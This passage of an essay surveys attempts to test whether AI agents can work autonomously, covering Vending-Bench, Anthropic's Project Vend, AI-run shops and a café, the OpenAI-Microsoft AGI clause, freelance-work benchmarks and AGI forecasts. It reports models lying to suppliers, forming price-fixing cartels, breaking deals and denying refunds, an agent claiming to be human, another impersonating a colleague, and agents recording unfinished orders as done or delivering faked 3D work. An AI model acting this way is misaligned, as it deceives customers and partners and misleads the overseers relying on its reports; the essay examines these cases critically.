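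The worst runs are more informative about autonomy. In the shortest one, Claude acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It then wrote to a support team that didn't exist, declared the business closed and, when the simulation kept charging $2 a day, tried to contact the FBI. Every model had some runs that went wrong, and it usually didn't recover. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them. An employer could hardly leave such an agent alone for a month, even if its average profit was good.

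The score leaves out the cost of computing, but including it would make little difference to Claude's result. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, which would have cost around $75 at the $3 per million that Anthropic then charged for input. Claude's average gain was more than $1,700.

A later, harder version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average final account balance across five runs. Futurism reports just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, both starting with $500. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

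All three models multiplied their money more than tenfold, the ratio Suleyman asks for, though over a year instead of a few months. But Opus 5 made less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn, a figure that doesn't come from a person's actual run. A tenfold gain is hard to interpret without knowing how easy the market is. Multiplying $500 tenfold is also much easier than multiplying $100,000 tenfold, since a small seller can grow a great deal before running out of customers.

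*MerchantBench* simulates online retail, the business Suleyman had in mind. It tests whether agents can find, list and price products over a long period in which some decisions take much longer than others to show results. This delay makes trading hard to learn, because an agent may order more of a bad product before discovering that it is bad.

### Profits from lying

Opus 5's record also involved a lot of bad behaviour. TechRepublic reports that it invented bids from rival suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same street and started coordinating their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon undercut it.

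It is unclear how much the cheating earned. Both reports link the $11,182 to the competition, but TechFeed, which summarises another report, gives that figure as Opus 5's average when running a machine alone. TechFeed puts Opus 5 second in the competition with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. TechFeed's version fits better with the benchmark's five-run average.

Results from earlier Claude models suggest that honesty and profit can conflict. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors but also made less money. The bad behaviour returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other internal simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in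 9 of 12 runs.

Dishonesty isn't always necessary, though. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won a competition with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The claim comes from Sam Altman, who runs GPT-5.5's developer, though he was citing Andon Labs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this cheating. In *Andon Labs*, hugobowne quotes the prompt for the competitive version, which threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. Human employees might also cheat if only the top earners would keep their jobs. But Suleyman's test creates a similar incentive because it rewards only money. Fixing prices well may take real skill in planning and negotiation, so an agent that cheats may still be capable. However, nobody could safely leave it in charge of a business, and that is the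 main reason for wanting to know whether it can work alone.

### A vending machine in an office

Real customers are harder to simulate than vending machines. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to just under $800.

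Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at refusing people. Anthropic's staff talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports much better results from the second phase. Anthropic switched to newer models, let Claudius see what it had paid for each item and gave it a web browser and a customer database. Claudius also got an AI manager named Seymour Cash and an AI colleague that designed merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

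Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedure that required Claudius to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The AI manager helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model, so the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Anyone who tries to replace human supervision with a second copy of the agent faces the same problem.

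Most of the remaining failures involved things a human shopkeeper would find suspicious. The agents nearly signed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, but an employee told them about a 1958 law that bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine, they manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

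People also did a lot of the work. They stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and stepped in when the agents had trouble with customers. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers directly, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Phase two therefore shows that an agent can choose products and set profitable prices when people handle the exceptions, which is useful but well short of running a business alone.

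Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs is more optimistic. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says that a year after the launch, he doesn't think humans could do much better at running the machine. He gives no figures, and the same article describes a trial that went less well. About 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent named Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter, but it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before, and the supplies only just arrived in time. Petersson explained that the agent does well with one task but gets overwhelmed by many at once, which is a weakness for running a shop.

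### A shop and a café

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. In San Francisco it gave an agent named Luna $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test, to open a shop and make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent alone totals $270,000, so the shop can't survive on its starting money. The founders are using the shop to find out what agents can and can't yet do, and wrote in a blog post that they weren't trying to build a chain.

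Luna, which ran on a Claude model, chose the stock, designed the interior and hired staff by video call. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), people helped with the lease and the permits. Luna failed to tell job applicants at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI. It also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but found someone at the last minute. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so they won't lose wages if Luna manages badly.

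In late April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) described Luna as "reportedly profitable". After four months, the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites the New York Times. Four months' rent accounts for $30,000 of this. Some of the rest was presumably one-time setup costs, but an ordinary new shop has to recover those too.

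The shop's problems were mainly in management. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Staff arrived late 27 times without consequences. Luna posted one employee's salary in a channel all staff could read. Kaia Rivera, an employee, said that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things, and that an AI boss with no humans around wouldn't work. Her extra work doesn't appear in the accounts, but a test of autonomy should record that kind of help.

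The other business is a café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026 with an agent named Mona in charge and a budget of $21,000. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The agent arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. These tasks are tedious and have many steps, and a first-time café owner might well have found them difficult.

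Daily ordering went much worse. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers and sometimes forgot to order bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the model's limited working memory, since Mona could no longer see what it had already bought. That may explain the gloves, but it doesn't explain why Mona ordered eggs that the café couldn't cook.

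The café's sales show why a short trial can mislead. On May 15, PYMNTS presented the business as a success in its headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Three days earlier, Landymore had reported that the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. By November, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026). If each purchase were worth $8, that would be less than $80 a day, compared with roughly $240 a day in the first weeks. Some early customers may have come out of curiosity about the AI manager. A fair test would either hide the AI from customers or run long enough for that curiosity to fade.

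Mona also couldn't pass the coffee test; people make all the coffee. According to Lichtenberg, Lukas Petersson joked at a Fortune conference that "There's no API for a coffee maker", meaning that software has no standard way to control one. An agent can therefore do much of a café owner's paperwork without being able to make coffee.

### Has any agent paid its own way?

None of these businesses is a documented case of an agent covering all its own running costs. The café falls far short of this, since Tuutti reports that on many days Mona's tokens alone cost at least as much as the café earned, before rent, wages and coffee beans. A human owner with so few customers would also lose money, but wouldn't have to spend a large part of the revenue on making decisions.

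Anthropic's vending machines are the best candidates, since they made a profit in most weeks of the second phase. But Anthropic doesn't state whether it deducted the cost of computing or of its partners' time. If staff spent even five hours a week on the machines at $20 an hour, the business would need another $100 a week to cover their time.

One unusual case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the programmer and artist Andy Ayrey set up to post on social media. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. That October an unknown person created a cryptocurrency inspired by the chatbot's posts, the chatbot promoted it, and people sent coins to the wallet that Ayrey managed on its behalf. The coins were soon worth more than $1 million on paper, enough to pay for a great deal of computing. But the money came from gifts and a speculative craze, and a person controlled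 the wallet. The case is a strong argument for requiring repeated runs and a record of human help.

Agents can also earn money by doing freelance jobs for clients. They then don't need to find a product and customers for it, which the agents in these trials struggled to do, and their work is easier to compare with a person's.

### When a company earns the money

OpenAI and Microsoft also connected AGI with money, in their case a company's profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft was due to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The two companies therefore needed a more precise definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. In December 2024, The Information reported that they had chosen to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total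 profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion.

In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end revenue sharing between the companies and, if it came before the end of 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify who would sit on the panel or what standard they would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged, but didn't disclose it.

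New terms on April 27, 2026 seem to have made the question irrelevant. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

The $100 billion threshold made sense as a way to divide money, since it ensured that investors could get their full return before Microsoft lost its rights. It was very weak evidence of general ability, partly because the number came from the limits on investors' returns. If OpenAI had raised twice as much money on the same terms, AGI would have required twice as much profit, even if the machine's abilities were the same.

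A narrow product can also earn $100 billion in profit. Suppose 200 million people pay $20 a month for a translation app and the company keeps a quarter of the revenue as profit. It makes $12 billion a year and passes $100 billion in a little over eight years, even if the app never learns to do anything else. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took this as proof that its advertising software was an AGI.

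Low profits would also be poor evidence that a company lacked AGI. A company with AGI might give it away, spend all its revenue on new data centres or have to cut its prices to cost because a competitor has an equally good system.

A company's profit also reflects the work of its engineers, salespeople and lawyers. If an agent like Luna ever makes a profit, an observer can read its messages and work out which decisions were its own. Nobody could separate an AI system's contribution to $100 billion in profit from that of the thousands of employees who helped to earn it. An expert panel was a better test than the profit figure because it could examine the system directly, but its verdict would have meant little to outsiders unless it published its definition of AGI.

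## How well does AI do paid work that needs no body?

In November 2026 the best AI system completed 41% of a set of real freelance projects well enough for a client to accept the work, up from 2.5% a year earlier. AI had matched or beaten professionals in most comparisons on shorter office assignments by February 2026. These studies are the closest substitutes for an employment test of computer-based work, but they measure single assignments and don't show that a machine could hold any of the jobs involved.

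### Freelance programming for imaginary pay

In February 2025 Samuel Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from 1,488 software jobs on the freelance site Upwork. The jobs had paid $1 million in total, and the researchers credited a model with the fee for each one it completed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about $400,000.

Nobody paid the model anything, so this result only resembles one on the earnings form of the minimum-wage criterion. More than half of the money was for management tasks, in which the model read several freelancers' proposals and picked one. A model is much more likely to pick the right proposal by luck than to fix a bug by luck. SWE-Lancer also covered only software, one of the kinds of work that AI does best.

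### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI extended the idea to many other kinds of freelance work in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work at an average of $41 a project. They added some projects from elsewhere, removed unsuitable ones and were left with 240. Each consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work and the finished product the professional handed over.

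The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The freelancers reported these figures themselves.

One brief asks for five short animations that show off a new design of earbuds, along with 3D models of the earbuds and their case. The client supplies only a few images. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on this project, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

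Mazeika and colleagues test an AI agent on a project like this as follows:

1. The agent receives the brief and the files, with an instruction not to ask any questions.
2. It produces a complete deliverable.
3. A trained evaluator compares this with the freelancer's deliverable, usually in less than 20 minutes.
4. The evaluator decides whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it.
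5. Three evaluators judge the work independently, and the majority decides.

The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Many failures across all the agents were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, such as 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

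Manus also succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is half its automation rate.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were accurate, because almost every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). The team's own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, and two of the researchers judged 50 random cases themselves and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

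### From 2.5% to 41% in a year

The best score rose slowly at first, then very quickly. The figures up to July come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report on the latest leaderboard.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
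| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 came second in November with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of about one project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives no margin of error. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's 41.3% is about 6 percentage points either way, so its lead is too large to be due to chance.

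Part of the improvement since launch comes from giving the agents more resources. The first agents had a budget of at most $30 a project, and some had only an hour. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if it needed one and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also criticised the work until it had no more objections or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose computing costs more.

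These conditions are fairer, since clients don't expect a freelancer to design a house in an hour without the right software. The original 2.5% therefore probably understated what the models could do, though perhaps not by much. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though it also had extra time and software.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says the rate is doubling every three months. This fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is about four doublings in a little over a year. But at that pace the rate would pass 100% within another four months, so the trend has to slow soon.

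The automation rate can jump even when AI has improved only slightly. If a model's animations go from just below a client's standard to just above it, the rate rises sharply although the animations have changed only a little. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. The more than 60,000 evaluations pointed mostly to broad, continuous improvement, with little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow areas.

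### Work that only looks finished

As AI deliverables improve, their faults become harder to see. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block.

A person who opened the model would notice this immediately. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to save on human evaluators, and found that it was far too generous to new models:

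| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Its weakness was operating professional software, which the agents it judged also found difficult.

Human evaluators could have a milder version of this problem. In twenty minutes, an evaluator can easily reject an empty file but may not find a wrong measurement in a set of architectural drawings. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement between evaluators to fall as the work became more complex, so the 41% figure needs more checking than the 2.5% figure did.

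The choice of projects also affects the score. The team left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the automation rate lower than it would be for a random sample of Upwork jobs. But they also left out work that requires talking to clients, joining a team or waiting months for results, which probably raises the rate because AI would probably do badly at much of that work. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

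### GDPval: documents from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on occupations instead of work sold by freelancers. It covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, chosen from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience devised the tasks from their own work. There are 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and a task takes a professional about seven hours.

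In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The AI gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and produces another spreadsheet. This is useful work, but much tidier than the earbuds project, because the AI doesn't have to design anything and almost everything it needs is in two files.

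Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

The 74% is the share of comparisons that GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied, not the share of the work that AI can do. Suppose a second professional, exactly as good as the first, did the same tasks. If 14% of the comparisons were ties, the two would split the other 86% evenly, so the second professional would score 43% + 14% = 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore did better than the second professional would have, at least according to these judges.

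Ties also make a score easy to misread. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own AI system, gives only the win rate. By that measure, GPT-5.2 Pro would score 60% for the same work.

Newer models have probably passed 74%, but a newer model doesn't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of the test, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so Astra may have done worse partly because it stopped sooner.

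### Offices with clutter and colleagues

Each GDPval task comes with the right files attached, which rarely happens in an office. Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is somewhat closer to office work because its 480 tasks are set in 33 simulated workplaces full of files and software. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks.

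One task asks whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The agent has to find the facts of the breach and the relevant law among files about another client and privacy laws outside Europe. An average task takes a professional about two hours. The best model scored 24% at launch in January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% the following month.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) tests whether an agent can work with other people. Its 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, where language models play the employees. In one task, the agent has to move unfinished work into the next planning period, tell the people responsible, run a check on the code and revise its report after feedback from a manager. A script checks several points in each task and gives partial credit, according to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on the same simulated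 company.

The best agent completed 24% of the tasks at launch and 30% by 2025. Some agents had trouble with the social side of office work. One couldn't find the colleague it needed to consult in the company chat, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Comparing finished spreadsheets would not reveal this kind of behavior.

In both tests, somebody still tells the agent what to do. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmarks, the agent has to work out more of this itself. In the legal version, it has to discover what a client actually needs, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 41.4%. The tax version has 50 assignments spread over 1,789 files, and the agent must notice problems that the client may have overlooked. Surge AI reports that the best model on the tax version, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, where a pass requires meeting 95% of the marking criteria.

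### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The models were much the same, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Mostly real commissions | Written by professionals | Written by professionals | Written for a simulated company |
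| Typical product | 3D models, videos, drawings | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers | Code, messages and reports |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours | Not reported here |
| What counts as success | A client would accept it, and it is as good as the freelancer's | Experts prefer it or call it a tie | It meets every criterion | It passes every checkpoint |
| First best score | 2.5% | 47.6% | 24% | 24% |
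| Later best score | 41.3% (November 2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 30% (2025) |

The time that tasks take people does not seem to fully explain the differences in scores between the three tests. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but its scores are far below GDPval's. Brand and Burnham give the length of freelance projects as one reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, but the Center for AI Safety found that on its own projects, AI was no less successful on work that had taken people longer. For example, transcribing a piece of music is quick for a skilled musician but was too hard for the models, while a model could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

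The kind of product matters more. Language models have had far more practice with text than with 3D models, and a freelance project often needs several files that fit together. If a house has three windows in the floor plan and two in the picture, a client will reject the work, however good each file is. Results on the Remote Labor Index support this explanation. AI has done best at sound effects, logos, reports and collecting data, and worst at projects such as architecture, where many files have to match.

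The tests also differ in their standard of success. GDPval's experts choose the better of two deliverables, which can still be unusable. Suppose an AI prepares ten quotes for medical equipment. Seven are clearer than the professional's, but three contain a price that would lose the company money. The AI could score 70%, but the company would have to check all ten quotes because it wouldn't know which three were wrong. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the work, which is closer to what Nilsson meant by doing a job acceptably.

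APEX-Agents is stricter in a different way, because an agent passes only if its work meets every criterion, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026). A rule like this can lower a score a lot. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a different benchmark with 122 public tasks from many professions, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available score but passed only 45.9% of the tasks.

Agents also lose marks when they have to find their instructions or materials. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply everything relevant, while APEX-Agents mixes it with irrelevant files and TheAgentCompany leaves some of it with colleagues. The tests differ in so many other ways that it is hard to tell how much this lowers scores. A cleaner experiment would use the same tasks and marking for two groups of agents, giving one group only the relevant files and the other the whole folder.

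Finally, Mercor's reviewers used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to last, but a score of 30% doesn't mean that AI can do 30% of a consultant's work, because the benchmark leaves out the easier tasks, and AI might do most of those well.

### What all these tests leave out

None of these tests includes physical work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded even local photography, because somebody has to be there with a camera.

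The tests also don't measure how well an agent would do in the same job over time. The largest project in the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work, but the agent delivers everything at once and never has to work with the result afterwards. An employee who sets up a confusing spreadsheet in March will have to use it in June. Vending-Bench suggests that this matters, because in its long runs, agents that traded sensibly for weeks could still fail later.

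Learning on the job is missing for the same reason. A freelancer designing a tenth logo for the same client has learned that the client hates green, but the agent starts every project without such knowledge. Brand and Burnham point out that in all three benchmarks they reviewed, the AI receives one set of instructions and returns one set of results, without discussion or feedback. This probably makes some projects harder for the AI than for the original freelancer, who could send the client a draft.

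Nobody in these tests is responsible for errors, and a disastrous project lowers the score no more than a slightly disappointing one. Suppose an AI prepares 100 tax returns and saves a firm $200 on each, or $20,000 in total. If two of them contain mistakes that cost $15,000 each, the firm loses $10,000 overall, even though the other 98 are perfect. A human accountant can make the same mistakes, but she can also lose her licence, which gives her a reason to check the returns she is unsure about.

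Researchers can get somewhat closer to real employment by testing models on their own organisation's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2, which led the Remote Labor Index that month. One research institute is a small and unusual sample of employers, but the result fits Brand and Burnham's view that high benchmark scores indicate a good assistant for isolated tasks rather than a drop-in replacement for a worker.

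### What fraction of Nilsson's test could this support?

Nilsson wanted to know what fraction of jobs machines can do acceptably. No study described here tested a whole job, so none establishes that the fraction is above zero. The studies can still show how much of his test AI might pass if its scores kept rising.

GDPval covers 44 occupations. Even if we credited a machine with all of them, it would have less than 3% of the more than 1,500 job titles on Nilsson's list. The share could be much larger if we counted workers instead of job titles. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, which is a rough upper limit on the share a machine without a body could do.

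Multiplying the two best-known numbers (0.41 × 0.37 ≈ 0.15) doesn't show that AI can do 15% of all jobs. The 41% is a share of selected freelance projects, mostly in design and media, while the 37% is a share of jobs, most of which are ongoing posts with colleagues, meetings and a boss. Even if software could do 41% of the assignments in every one of those posts, it still couldn't fill any of them alone.

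Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI with a perfect score, able to do all current remote work "without overfitting", would probably have many of the general abilities that let people learn new jobs, so it could take over new jobs as they appeared. A calculator could replace the people who once did arithmetic for a living, but it could not learn their next jobs.

This argument depends mostly on the condition that AI systems don't overfit, which means learning the particular examples in a test instead of the skill behind them. The team keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so developers can't easily train on the answers. But they can still train on thousands of similar logos, animations and floor plans, so Chollet's objection to gaining skill from large amounts of data also applies here.

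Demand for freelance services is also shifting, and clients are asking for new combinations of skills, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork. Researchers could use this change to test Mazeika and colleagues' argument by adding projects to the Remote Labor Index each year from kinds of work that didn't exist when developers trained the models.

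## How much do forecast dates depend on the wording of the test?

As of late 2026, the most recent median forecasts for AGI and similar milestones, meaning the dates by which forecasters see a 50% chance of the machine existing, ranged from 2027 to 2098. Some of the spread comes from wording, since a machine that needs no body and can cost any amount should arrive before one that must do physical work cheaply. But more demanding definitions don't always get later dates. AI researchers gave dates 56 years apart for two almost identical milestones. They also expected machines that can do all work, including physical work, earlier than another panel expected machines that can do only office work.

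### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has run two questions about AGI since 2020. In late October 2026, the median forecast was September 3, 2027 for the first "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and November 8, 2030 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900 forecasters).

To count as weakly general AI, a single system must pass a typed Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in deliberately tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. None of these tasks requires a robot.

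The question about the first general AI system has stricter criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces in full for a market of its own. One system must do all of the following:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges do their best to unmask it.
- It controls a robot that builds a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
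- It answers at least 90% of questions correctly in a large set covering many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

The model car task requires some of the same abilities as the coffee test, such as using tools and doing steps in the right order. But the robot never has to enter a stranger's home or search for anything. Its developers can buy the same kit and practise for as long as they like, and they need only one successful demonstration to pass.

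The question could resolve even if no robot builds the car. It can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or on a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen.

The two questions differ in much more than the robot clause, so the three years between their medians can't be read as the time robots need to catch up with software. The question about the first general system has a longer and harder Turing test, and it alone includes tests of general knowledge and programming.

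Adding conditions to a test also makes the forecast date later, even when none of them is especially hard. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of passing the two-hour Turing test by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of building the car by then. If the two are independent, its chance of doing both by then is 25%, so the median date for doing both is later than 2028. In practice the two are probably related, since better AI helps with both, and this would make the delay smaller.

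The question about weakly general AI requires that the system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, but most language models have learned from a large part of the web, which contains many more. The median forecast date may therefore be later than the date when a machine first has the required abilities. To isolate the effect of the robot clause, Metaculus would have to ask the same people about the first general AI system twice, once with the model car requirement and once without it.

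Some people think even the stricter question is too easy. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the author worries that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself could still qualify. The market had only seven traders, who put the chance that the author wouldn't call the qualifying system AGI at 76%.

### The dates move when the wording doesn't

Forecasts made at different times can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the definition. In January 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* was December 2026. A few weeks later, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was April 2030. Both dates then moved later and came back again:

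| Forecasts as of | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.3 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

Between June and October 2026, the forecast date for the first general AI system moved more than two years earlier. Comparing the June figure for one question with the October figure for the other would give a gap of more than five years, nearly half of it because the figures are from different months.

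The Decoder reported that Metaculus forecasters' median date for weakly general AI was once January 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had expected in early 2020. That date proved too early, as the question was still open in October 2026.

Forecast dates also depend on whether the average is a mean or a median. On Manifold's copy of the question about the first general AI system, traders' expected date has been as late as 2036. An expected date is a mean, so a small chance that AGI takes a century makes it much later but hardly changes a median.

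### Coffee and cooking

The closest thing to a forecast for the coffee test is Manifold's market on whether a robot will pass it before 2029, under the rules described earlier. Its price implied a 56% chance in November 2025 and a 73% chance in May 2026.

This is weak evidence. By May, the Manifold market had 22 traders, who had bet a total of about Ṁ1,800 in play money. Play money gives robotics experts little reason to correct a bad price, and one enthusiast can change the price a lot in such a small market.

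A simple model shows how much. Many automated markets hold a pool of "yes" and "no" shares and keep the product of the two numbers constant. The price of "yes" is then the share of the pool made up of "no". If the pool starts with 1,000 of each, which is roughly the size of this market, it holds 886 "yes" and 1,128 "no" shares when the price is 56%. A trader who spends Ṁ516 on "yes" leaves 608 "yes" and 1,644 "no":

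1,644 / (1,644 + 608) ≈ 0.73

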